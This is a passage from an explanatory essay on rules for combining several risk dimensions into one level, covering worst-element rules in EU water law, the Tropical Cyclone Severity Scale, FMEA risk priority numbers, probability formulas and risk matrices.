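The maximum of noisy scores is also too high on average, even when each score is unbiased. If six sub-indices each have a true value of 90 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest will average about 103. An agency that published the highest score would typically report a level above the alarm line when every dimension was safely below it.

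### Correcting for the number of tests

The standard statistical remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. Ellis describes a version that requires a confidence of 0.95^(1/*m*) on each of *m* elements. For six elements that is 99.15%, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%.

The remedy makes real damage harder to detect. Suppose one element is truly failing, two standard errors below the boundary. A test at 95% confidence detects the failure 64% of the time, but a test at 99.15% confidence detects it only 35% of the time. Tony Warn, a policy manager at the Environment Agency, objected that somebody could add many clean elements to an assessment and so weaken the test on the failing one. This would bring back eclipsing, because harmless dimensions would again hide a harmful one.

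Ellis sees considerable merit in a compromise in which officials would carefully choose two or three elements, test each at 95%, and accept an overall false-alarm rate of 10 or 15% for borderline waters. This seems worth comparing with the alternatives only where officials can tell in advance which elements matter, because an untested element can't trigger an alarm.

Officials can also pool the evidence. They convert each element's confidence level into a *z-score*, the number of standard errors from the boundary that would produce that level. They then add the z-scores, divide by the square root of the number of elements, and convert the result back into a confidence level. In one of Ellis's examples, four elements give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a lake is moderate or better, and the pooled confidence is 97%.

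Pooling is suitable when several elements all measure the same problem, but risky when they measure different ones. For Llyn Helyg, a lake in Wales, the worst element gave only 20% confidence that the water was good, while the pooled figure was 99.5%. Geoff Phillips, who chaired the agency's lakes team, supplied the data for five lakes, some of it estimated, and said the results persuaded him to prefer "one out, all out". He expected too much phosphorus to show up clearly in at least one element.

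Designers must also decide whether to allow for uncertainty before or after taking the worst element. Suppose two elements each give 20% confidence that a site is moderate or better, and officials downgrade a site to poor only when confidence is below 5%. The Environment Agency's method uses the lower of the two figures, 20%, so the site stays moderate. Another method multiplies them, because a site is moderate or better only if both elements are. The result is 4%, so the site is downgraded to poor. The officials who discussed this in 2007 mostly preferred the agency's method. The two methods gave the same classes on the five lakes.

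### The precautionary reply

The same officials decided to keep "one out, all out" despite the false alarms. They thought that in practice different elements almost always respond to at least partly different pressures, and that a clearly poor result on one element is therefore enough to fail the site. In the terms used for air pollution, the elements are parallel hazards. The European Union also bases its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, under which incomplete proof of harm does not justify delaying action.

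The strength of this reply depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm wastes money on restoring a river that was fine, and may penalise a company that did nothing wrong. A missed failure lets damage continue, perhaps until it is hard to reverse. Where a missed failure would do much more harm, it is reasonable to accept a false-alarm rate of 26.5% in borderline cases.

But precaution is a reason to let the worst dimension decide, and it doesn't require taking every noisy reading at face value. British officials gave each element the benefit of the doubt and then took the worst result. They also agreed to choose the method before seeing the data, so that no one could apply "one out, all out", find that no element failed, and then try pooling in the hope of a different answer.

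### When everything but the worst element gets worse

The maximum does not reflect the other dimensions, and this became a legal problem on the river Weser in northern Germany. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), the federal waterways authority approved a plan in 2011 to deepen the river for larger container ships. The authority accepted that dredging would harm some of the water bodies, but argued that this was not "deterioration" under the directive because none of them would drop to a lower class.

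An environmental group sued. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, pointed out that under the authority's reading, once a single element had put a water body in a low class, every other element could get worse without counting as deterioration. For example, plants in a river with terrible fish stocks would have no protection.

In 2015, the CJEU ruled that deterioration occurs as soon as one quality element falls by one class, even if the water body as a whole stays in the same class. If the element is already in the lowest class, any worsening counts as deterioration.

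The ruling keeps the maximum for the overall status and adds a separate test for each element. This is a good solution for any system that can track its dimensions separately, because the overall level can stay simple while a change in any dimension can still trigger action. But the test only detects a change of class, so an element can still fall from the top of "good" to the bottom without triggering anything.

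In 2026 the EU added to the directive a definition of deterioration that matches the case law and two exemptions, one for temporary deterioration and one for deterioration through relocation. According to the Council of the European Union's *Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), member states may also publish extra maps of the status of their waters.

Industry groups want both rules loosened. Water News Europe's April 2026 article *WFD revision* reports the Federation of Norwegian Industries' view that under "one out, all out", any industrial discharge risks counting as deterioration. The federation adds that old pollution in the sediment can keep a water body below good status whatever a company does today.

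These complaints concern two different rules. Replacing "one out, all out" with an average would change the overall status of many rivers, but it wouldn't remove the court's element-by-element test. The European Commission is planning a wider overhaul of the water laws. Campaign groups lodged a complaint on September 8, 2026, accusing the Commission of going ahead without enough evidence, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (2026).

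### How the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale works

The designers of the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale tried to fix the problem by changing the rule so that a second severe hazard can raise the category. *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* explains how they built the scale from records of 90 landfalls in the North Atlantic between 1996 and 2018.

The designers first rated each hazard separately. Wind keeps its Saffir-Simpson category, with 0 for anything weaker than a hurricane. Surge is category 1 from 0.75 metres, because lower surges had done little damage in the past, and category 5 from 4 metres. Rain is category 5 from 750 millimetres. The wind thresholds were based on years of research, but there was no similar research for surge and rain, so the designers spaced the intermediate thresholds evenly. They acknowledge that such choices are subjective.

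The final category is never below the highest hazard rating. A tie for the highest rating adds one level if that rating is 3 or more, and only the most extreme combinations reach category 6. Live Science's *'Now is the time'* gives the example of a storm rated 2 for surge and 3 for both wind and rain, which becomes a category 4.

Adding the ratings directly would break these conditions. A storm rated 5, 0 and 0 would total 5, while one rated 2, 2 and 2 would total 6 and seem worse. The designers therefore convert each rating to points and add those instead. Hurricane Florence in 2018 was rated 1 for wind, 4 for surge and 5 for rain, which are worth 0.5, 20 and 40 points. The total is 60.5 (the paper prints 65.5), so Florence is a category 5.

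With these points, a sum can work like a maximum. A rating of 5 is worth 40 points and a 4 is worth 20, so the two combinations that define category 6, two 5s or a 5 and two 4s, both total 80. A rating of 1 is worth almost nothing, so minor hazards can't add up to a major one.

### What the new scale changes

Of the 90 landfalls, 27 kept their wind-scale category and 63 moved up, 55 of them by one or two categories. The two that rose by five were both landfalls of Tropical Storm Allison in 2001, which brought about 900 millimetres of rain to Texas.

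For Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the designers mapped the category at each location. On the wind scale, Harvey was only a tropical storm in most of the affected region. On the new scale, the categories ranged from 0 at the edges to 5 around Houston and Port Arthur, where rain was the main hazard.

Most of the change comes from including surge and rain, and a plain maximum would include them too. The table compares the three methods for six of the storms. The plain maximum column shows the highest of each storm's three ratings.

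| Storm and place of landfall | Wind | Surge | Rain | Wind scale | Plain maximum | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison (2001), Texas | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Florence (2018), North Carolina | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Katrina (2005), Louisiana/Mississippi | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Maria (2017), Puerto Rico | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Matthew (2016), Cuba | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
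| Wilma (2005), Mexico | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The paper lists 14 storms that reach category 5 or 6 on the new scale. The extra conditions changed the category of only three: Matthew, Wilma and Michael (2018), which had both wind and surge at 5. The other 11 are all in category 5 because one hazard is at 5, whether their second-worst hazard is at 4 (four storms), 3 (six storms) or 1 (Allison).

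### How far this repairs the maximum

The new scale only partly fixes the problem with taking the maximum, and it works best at the top of its range. If one hazard is rated 5, the other two can have 36 combinations of ratings from 0 to 5. A plain maximum puts all 36 in category 5. The new scale moves 12 of them up to category 6 and leaves 24 in category 5. Those 24 range from a storm with no other hazard to one with the others rated 4 and 3, and Maria and Allison both fall in this group.

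The repair also gives up part of the maximum's appeal, because the category no longer always matches the most severe hazard. A storm with two hazards at 3 gets a category 4. The designers accept this because two major hazards together are worse than one. But category 4 now covers both this storm and one with a single hazard at 4, and people may need to prepare for them differently.

The scale also puts some storms in the same category when a plain maximum would separate them, because a storm with two or more dimensions tied for highest at 4 and a storm with a single 5 can both be category 5.

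In principle, forecasters could repair the rule completely by comparing storms by their worst hazard, then breaking ties by the second-worst and then by the third. This would rank Maria above Florence, and Florence above Allison, without any arithmetic on the ratings. But three ratings from 0 to 5 can form 56 combinations, even ignoring which hazard is which, and that is too many levels to give each its own advice. The method is more useful for deciding which of several storms needs attention first than for warning the public.

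The designers compared their scale with the 20 costliest US storms of the period. It puts 16 of them at category 3 or above, including nine of the top ten. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it doesn't show how many less costly storms also got high categories. The exception in the top ten is Sandy (2012), which was a category 2 where it came ashore. Most of its damage occurred about 150 kilometres further north, around New York, where the surge exceeded 4 metres and would have rated a 5. The error came from the choice of location, and no rule for combining the three ratings would have corrected it.

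The scale also doesn't account for hazards that make each other worse. A high surge can stop rivers from draining into the sea, so moderate rain floods the land behind the coast. If surge and rain are both rated 2, the storm stays at category 2 even when together they cause a serious flood.

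## Multiplying the ratings

Taking the maximum works for parallel hazards but not for the factors of a single risk, because it would give a disaster of the highest severity the highest level even if it almost never happened. Multiplying the factors avoids this problem. Multiplication is exactly right when the factors are actual quantities, but engineers often multiply ratings instead.

### Expected loss

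Suppose a flood has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would do $50 million of damage. Multiplying the two gives an *expected loss* of $1 million a year, which is the average cost over a long run of similar years. Probability and money are both on ratio scales, so the product is an actual amount of money. It is also correct here to let greater damage compensate for lower probability, since a flood that is half as likely and twice as costly does the same damage on average.

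FEMA, the US disaster agency, does this calculation for 18 natural hazards in every county. According to its *Expected Annual Loss*, the agency multiplies the value exposed to a hazard, the number of events per year and the share of the value that a typical event destroys. If a hazard threatens $2 billion of buildings, strikes once in 20 years and destroys 1% of their value, the expected loss is $1 million a year. To add deaths and injuries to the total, FEMA counts each death, or every ten injuries, as $11.6 million. It ranks communities after calculating these totals.

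Converting frequency and severity to ratings before multiplying them can reverse the order of two risks. Krisper repeats an example in which one fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour and another loses ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. But under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating and the second would get a higher severity rating, so the second would rank as the greater risk.

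A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million, but a town might easily recover from the smaller loss and never recover from the larger one. A designer who worries about catastrophes should therefore publish the severity as well as the product.

### The risk priority number

*Failure mode and effects analysis* is a method for finding how a product or process could go wrong. A team lists the possible failures and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). Higher ratings are worse, so a 10 for detection means that no known technique would catch the problem in time. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, and usually works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

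The method dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, reproduce a textbook example for a car's cooling fan:

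| Failure | S | O | D | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor mounted at the wrong angle | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Fan vibrates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Motor burns out | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Motor off-centre or crooked in its housing | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

The most severe failure ranks last. That order may be right, because the failure is also unlikely and fairly easy to catch. But nobody can tell from the ratings, since an occurrence rating of 6 doesn't mean that a failure happens three times as often as one rated 2.

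Ratings can be far from proportional to the frequencies they represent. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports a probability scale from two English hospitals on which 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure rated 9 is therefore roughly nine times as frequent as one rated 8, but its rating is only 12.5% higher. If the detection ratings are equal, a failure with severity 9 and probability 8 gets the same product as one with severity 8 and probability 9, although the second happens about nine times as often.

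### A thousand combinations on 120 values

Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that three ratings from 1 to 10 can form 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products. The products are also unevenly spaced. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) notes that no product falls between the two highest, 900 and 1,000.

Most combinations score low. The scale runs to 1,000, but 862 of the combinations score below 360, and only 60 score above 500, the midpoint.

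Fifteen combinations of ratings have a product of 360, so they all get the same priority. Wheeler compares two of them, using the car industry's definitions. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it at the design stage. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that also occurs in about one vehicle in three, but engineers can't catch it at that stage.

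Barsalou describes a similar tie at 120:

| | S | O | D | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to life or limb, with excellent detection | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Problem that customers barely notice, with little or no detection | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

The car industry's handbook has since replaced the number with an action priority table, which rates the threat to life "high" and the other problem "low".

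Twenty-four combinations of ratings give a product of 120, and their severity ratings include 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Someone who sees only the product can't tell whether the team was worried about a deadly failure or a hidden one. Publishing the three ratings beside it would solve this with almost no extra work.

### How a low rating cancels a severe one

Because no rating is below 1, the product is strictly increasing in each rating, which is an advantage over the maximum. However, it goes too far in letting low ratings on some dimensions offset a high rating on another.

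A product changes in proportion to each rating, so lowering a rating from 2 to 1 halves the score, while lowering it from 10 to 9 reduces the score by only a tenth. A failure rated (5, 6, 2) scores 60. If its severity doubles to 10 and its detection rating improves from 2 to 1, it still scores 60, because the one-step change in detection cancels the five-step change in severity.

This can also send effort to the wrong place. For the threat to life rated (10, 6, 2), one step of improvement has very different effects:

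- Severity from 10 to 9 lowers the number to 108.
- Occurrence from 6 to 5 lowers it to 100.
- Detection from 2 to 1 lowers it to 60.

A team that wants a lower number will therefore look first at detection, which was already excellent.

Krisper questions whether detecting a hazard makes it less severe. It doesn't, but it can reduce the risk, because a fault that inspectors catch at the factory never reaches a driver. The calculation should therefore include detection as the probability that a fault gets through, but a rating from 1 to 10 isn't a probability.

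Fixed thresholds make compensation more dangerous. Some customers require their suppliers to act on every failure that scores above a set number, although Barsalou cites advice against this. With a threshold of 100, a failure rated (10, 9, 1) scores 90 and needs no action, even though it is lethal and very frequent. The score is below the threshold only because of the detection rating of 1. If the team was too optimistic and that rating should have been 5, the correct score is 450.

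### Bowles's criticism

The best-known technical critique is a 2003 paper by John Bowles, published in a journal in 2005 as *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*. He calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" and lists four problems: it treats ordinal ratings as quantities, leaves gaps in its scale, gives very different failures the same number, and is unevenly sensitive to small changes.

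Shebl and colleagues show how unevenly the product responds to a one-point change, using two failures that both score 192. With severity listed first, an extra point of severity adds 64 to the product for a failure rated (3, 8, 8) but only 24 for one rated (8, 3, 8). They also report Bowles's argument that comparing the products generally requires some cost that relates a change on one scale to a change on another.

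Gaps do little harm when the number only has to put failures in order, and a ranking with 120 levels is finer than most teams need. Multiplying ordinal ratings is a much more serious problem because it can put failures in the wrong order. Using fewer levels for each rating doesn't help. One of Wheeler's clients switched to ratings of 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations still produced only 16 values.

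Small errors in the ratings also multiply. If the correct ratings for a failure are (5, 5, 5), its number should be 125, but a team that rates everything one step too low gets 64, and one that rates everything one step too high gets 216. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the numbers varied by an order of magnitude, even among experienced assessors.

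### The defence that it only prompts discussion

Defenders reply that nobody should take the number so literally. The 2018 nuclear-waste analysis says it "is not a measure of risk, but of risk priority". One reader replied to Wheeler that the number aids engineering judgement but doesn't replace it, and that textbooks already tell teams to deal with any life-threatening failure, whatever its number. Another reader thought that engineers argue too much about scoring and too little about whether they have described the failures and their causes properly.

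The evidence from the English hospitals partly supports this. Two teams analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. When Shebl and colleagues compared the results with three years of incident reports, they found 22 relevant incidents. Nine involved kinds of failure that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. Better scoring would not have helped with these nine, because a formula can only rank failures that are on the list.

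The teams' ratings didn't match the reports well either, although this is weaker evidence because hospital staff report only a small share of errors. Shebl and colleagues conclude that the discussion is useful and scores may guide it, but that teams shouldn't make lowering the number their goal.

This argument is a convincing defence of discussion, but not of the number. Defenders of the number still claim that it is useful for setting priorities, and only for that, but the tie at 120 shows a case where it fails to set them. The argument also doesn't support using the number in a warning system that issues an alert automatically when a score passes a threshold.

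Emert and colleagues make a more careful case, accepting the usual criticisms and treating the number only as a "monotone surrogate score" for comparing methods within one workflow. They scored 44 possible failures in proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment, first with no checks on individual patients' treatment plans and then with each of three methods of checking. Checks based on machine log files lowered the total by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%.

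Monotonicity supports some of these comparisons but not all. If one method's ratings were at least as low as another's on every failure, its total would also be at least as low, however the steps were numbered. But log files did best on delivering the treatment and recording it, while measurements helped across a wider range of steps, including planning and setup. Numbering the steps differently could therefore change the gap between 40.3% and 34.7%, and perhaps reverse it. The report warns against reading its ranking as a general order of merit.

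### Ordering by severity first

Wheeler proposes replacing the product with a three-digit code. The team rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, occurrence and detection, and writes the ratings side by side in that order, so each of the 125 possible combinations has its own code. Sorting the codes from highest to lowest puts the most severe failures at the top. Occurrence decides the order among failures of equal severity, and detection breaks any remaining ties.

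The team can relabel one or more scales without changing the order, as long as each scale's steps stay in order. A 4 for severity doesn't have to match a 4 for detection. But severity almost entirely determines the order, which is close to the "dictatorial" ranking that Welsch found to be the only continuous option for scales that can't be compared with each other.

Severity-first ordering never lets the other two ratings make up for a lower severity. One reader asked whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. On scales with nine or more levels, 811 is a failure of severity 8 that almost never happens and that checks are almost certain to catch, while 799 has severity 7, happens very often and is very hard to detect. Severity-first ordering ranks 811 higher. Multiplying the ratings gives 8 for 811 and 567 for 799, which seems much closer to the truth.

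As a compromise, another reader sorts failures first by broad severity class (9 to 10, then 4 to 8, then 1 to 3) and then by risk priority number within each class. A deadly failure can then never rank below a cosmetic one. Severities 7 and 8 are both in the middle class, so 799 goes back above 811. The product still decides the order within each class, so its faults remain on a smaller scale.

Franceschini and Galetto propose a method that only compares ratings, without arithmetic. If severity, occurrence and detection are equally important, the method gives each failure the lowest of its three ratings, which is equivalent to a logical AND. The vibrating fan then comes first with a 4. If severity matters most and detection least, the off-centre motor comes first. The method needs comparable levels on the three scales, and with equal importance a single low rating still sets the result, however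 high the other two are.

The remaining option is to replace the ratings with real quantities. An article in Quality Digest multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability, then divides by 11 minus the detection rating. The product is an expected cost in dollars, but the division reintroduces the earlier problem, since raising the detection rating from 9 to 10 doubles the result and raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 11%. Multiplying instead by the probability that the fault escapes detection would give a true expected loss.

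### The chance that at least one hazard occurs

Parallel hazards need a different kind of product. If several hazards are independent, multiplying their chances of *not* happening gives the chance that none of them happens. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

If three hazards each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one is 27.1%. The false-alarm formula for European rivers is the same calculation with equal probabilities.

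Independence means that one hazard's occurrence doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability of at least one hazard would be 10% if the three always occurred together and 30% if no two ever did. Wind, surge and rain often arrive in the same storm, so 27.1% would probably be too high for them.

Earthquake forecasts use the same kind of figure. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gave a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region before 2043. According to The Inertia, a 2026 update raised the 30-year chance to 74.1%, with 34.3% for the Hayward-Rodgers Creek fault system and 25.5% for the San Andreas. If the two systems were independent, the chance of a large earthquake on at least one of them would be 51.1%. The region's other faults account for the rest of the 74.1%, which is more than twice the chance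 for Hayward-Rodgers Creek, the most dangerous system.

The two kinds of product behave very differently when one hazard is likely and the others aren't:

| Probabilities | All three occur (plain product) | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 90%, 1%, 1% | 0.009% | 90.2% |
| 90%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 90% |

A small probability makes the plain product small, but in the other formula, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, it becomes a factor close to 1 and barely changes the result. The result can never fall below the highest single probability, so an unlikely hazard can't lower the rating of a likely one. Many small hazards can still trigger an alarm together. Seven at 10% each give a 52.2% chance of at least one, which would exceed a 50% alarm threshold. That alarm would be justified if the hazards were independent and equally serious.

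CVSS, a widely used score for software vulnerabilities, contains both kinds of product. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* multiply four values for how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, and use the "at least one" form for the flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each high impact counts as 0.56, so three together give 0.915. The formula serves only to combine these values, which aren't probabilities, without going above 1.

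The formula is monotone only for scores between 0 and 1. Above 1, raising a score can lower the result. If we divide the sub-indices from the running example by 100, the formula gives 1.162 for A and 1.008 for C, so C seems safer than A even though C is at least as bad on every dimension.

Even with true probabilities, the formula leaves out how bad each hazard would be. Three hazards at 10% give 27.1% whether they would cost $1 million or $1 billion each. To include severity, a designer can multiply each hazard's probability by its loss and add up these expected losses. The hazards don't have to be independent for this sum to work, as long as the loss figures account for any extra damage the hazards do together.

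## Looking the level up in a table

A lookup table can account directly for the extra damage that hazards cause together, because each combination is given its own level. The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale puts a storm with surge and rain both rated 2 in category 2, but a table could assign that combination a 3 without changing any other cell.

### What a table can express

If the inputs are categories, a table can reproduce any other rule, because it can list the result for every combination. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for defence projects, reproduces a shipping table in which each cell holds the sum of a frequency rating and a severity rating. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* describes tables from two standards committees, which number the rows and columns from 1 to 5, multiply them, and group cells with similar products. A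 table filled in by multiplication has all the faults of the product rule, and its colours make the arithmetic harder to notice.

Each cell is set separately, so the work grows quickly as dimensions are added. With five categories per dimension, three dimensions need 125 cells and six need 15,625. Nobody can think carefully about 15,625 combinations, so tables are practical only for two or three dimensions.

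It is also easy to fill in a table inconsistently. There are about 10^15 ways to assign four levels to a five-by-five table, and only 731,808 of them are monotone. A table is monotone if no cell has a lower level than a neighbour on a less severe side, so checking a five-by-five table takes only 40 comparisons. *Risk management*, an article in the oil-industry journal JPT, found that most of the papers it examined had illogically coloured tables, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

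### Cox's three conditions

A *risk matrix* is a lookup table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Red cells usually stand for the highest level, green for the lowest and yellow for anything between. The best-known criticism of these tables is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, who asked when the colours agree with the actual size of the risks. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, goes through the proofs. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, the true risk is their product, and the matrix has to meet three conditions:

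- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a line along which likelihood and severity both rise can't go from a green cell to a red one without crossing a cell of some other colour. A slight worsening therefore can't take a hazard from the lowest level to the highest.
- *Consistent colouring*: a cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. The condition for green is the mirror image. Yellow is only for cells that lie between red and green or overlap with both.

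These conditions rule out most of the tables that people might draw, even though each requires little. Weak consistency, for instance, places no restriction on yellow cells.

Under weak consistency, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell lies directly to the left of a red one, and their shared edge is at severity *s* and runs from likelihood *a* up to likelihood *b*. A hazard just left of the top of the edge is green and has a risk of almost *s* × *b*, while a hazard just right of the bottom is red and has a risk barely above *s* × *a*. Since *b* is greater than *a*, the green hazard has the larger risk, which breaks weak consistency. With the edge at severity 0.67, for example, a green hazard with severity 0.66 and likelihood 0.65 has a risk of 0.43, while a red one with severity 0.68 and likelihood 0.35 has a risk of 0.24. The same argument works for a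 horizontal edge. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours, because with only two, red and green would have to share an edge somewhere.

Red can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either. Each cell there includes risks with a likelihood or severity close to zero, and these are smaller than some of the risks in the green cell at the bottom left.

Together the three conditions leave only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with three colours:

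| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | green | yellow | red |
| Medium | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low | green | green | green |

Even this matrix puts some risks in the wrong order. If each category covers a third of the scale, a hazard with the maximum severity and a likelihood of 0.30 is green, with a risk of 0.30. A hazard at 0.35 on both axes is yellow, with a risk of only 0.12.

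Many designers would also refuse to assign the lowest level to a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome. The American military table that Krisper reproduces is more cautious. It has no "high" cell next to a "low" one, but it rates a catastrophic event "medium" even when improbable.

The ban on red in the bottom row depends on a scale that goes down to zero. UK Ministry of Defence guidance describes matrices with logarithmic axes, where values typically increase tenfold from one band to the next. If the lowest band runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 a year, an event that would kill 10,000 people still means between one and ten expected deaths a year, and red may be the right colour. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) argues that logarithmic axes ease some of the limitations of ordinary ones. Logarithmic axes don't remove the problem at the edges, because the argument about *a*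 and *b* requires only that risk rises with likelihood.

### Poor resolution and reversed rankings

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The three-by-three matrix above shows why. If hazards are spread evenly over it, 43% of pairs share a colour, so the matrix can't rank them. Another 44% combine yellow with green or red, and their order may be wrong. Only the 12% that combine red with green are certain to be in the right order.

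Hazards in the same cell can also differ greatly in risk. If each band on both axes covers a tenfold range, the largest risk in a cell is a hundred times the smallest.

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards are the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the example behind this. The matrix has two rows and two columns. It rates a hazard "high" if both likelihood and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. The likelihood of each hazard is a constant minus its severity. With a constant of 0.75 and the border between low and high at 0.5, three such hazards come out like this:

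| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | medium |

Every "low" hazard on this line has a risk of at least 0.125, and every "medium" one has a risk below that. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of hazards from the two levels in the wrong order, whereas coin tosses would rank half of them correctly on average.

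The example is artificial, but negative correlation is common in practice. Managers work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, so those become rare while minor ones keep happening.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this problem in 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the actual infections in the right order by colour. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and no infection rated low had a risk above 3, but the risks within the low group differed by a factor of about 1,000.

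The researchers had to add four invented hazards, taken from a curve they fitted to the data, to produce a reversal. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus was rated low with a risk of 10 on the same curve. They concluded that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect here, and that people should not abandon the method wholesale. This is mild reassurance at best, because the real infections fell into only two of the four levels, which left few chances for a reversal.

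### The defenders' reply

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but denies that they justify giving up matrices. Talbot is a risk consultant who also promotes software for building matrices. Talbot argues mainly that people use a matrix to sort a long list of risks into a few groups, so whether a risk ranks third or fourth hardly matters. Using a matrix also keeps a workshop on track and gets people talking, which can be more useful than the rating itself. According to Talbot, most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own, without clear definitions of the risks or any estimate of what it would cost to reduce them.

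Talbot is partly right. A coarse sort is often all that anyone needs, and much of Cox's "poor resolution" is simply coarseness. But a table can also reverse rankings, which can put a large risk in the group that nobody looks at. Talbot's claim that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of pairs is too strong, since anybody with decent estimates of likelihood and loss can multiply them and compare every pair.

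Talbot's example matrix labels each cell with the sum of its two ratings. Multiplying the ratings instead would rank some cells differently, although the article says the practical result would be the same. For example, (1, 5) and (3, 3) both add up to 6, but their products are 5 and 9.

The Ministry of Defence is more cautious. Its guide recommends matrices as a first sift, to decide which safety issues need proper analysis, and advises against using them alone for complex or high-consequence issues. It also warns about *accident splitting*, in which an analyst divides one safety issue into several accidents that each look less risky. For example, an accident that happens once in eight years falls in the band from once a year to once in ten years. If the analyst lists its two equally common causes as separate accidents, the overall risk is unchanged, but each accident happens once in 16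 years and falls in the band below.

The defence is much weaker for warning systems. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* describes a preferred practice of treating the colours as aids to a decision rather than clear-cut rules. That works when a committee meets to discuss a list of risks. But when a weather service publishes the colour itself as its decision, the table has to be right because no discussion follows.

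### The Sydney rainfall matrix

Two researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology have designed a matrix for this purpose. Their example in Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, is a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours:

| Probability | More than 100 mm | More than 150 mm | More than 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (70% or more) | orange | red | red |
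| Likely (40% to under 70%) | yellow | orange | red |
| Possible (10% to under 40%) | yellow | yellow | orange |
| Unlikely (under 10%) | none | none | none |

The matrix also has a column for 100 mm or less, which never produces a warning. The forecaster has to choose one likelihood for each of the other columns, and the highest level among the selected cells becomes the warning level.

In the paper's example, the forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm of rain, which counts as "likely" and falls in a yellow cell. More than 150 mm and more than 200 mm are both "possible", but that rating is yellow for 150 mm and orange for 200 mm, so the service issues an orange warning. The small chance of extreme rain sets the level, even though moderate rain is much more likely.

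This design combines two of the earlier rules by using a table to combine likelihood and severity, then taking the worst of the results. The Ministry of Defence notes that analysts using an ordinary matrix find it hard to decide which combination of likelihood and severity to enter, since a fire can cause anything from no harm to many deaths. A forecaster using Taggart and Wilke's design doesn't have to choose, because every severity gets its own likelihood.

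The framework requires every matrix to be monotone along its rows and columns and to give no warning in its bottom row. Severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so a yellow cell in that row would mean a permanent yellow warning.

### Why the categories have to be nested

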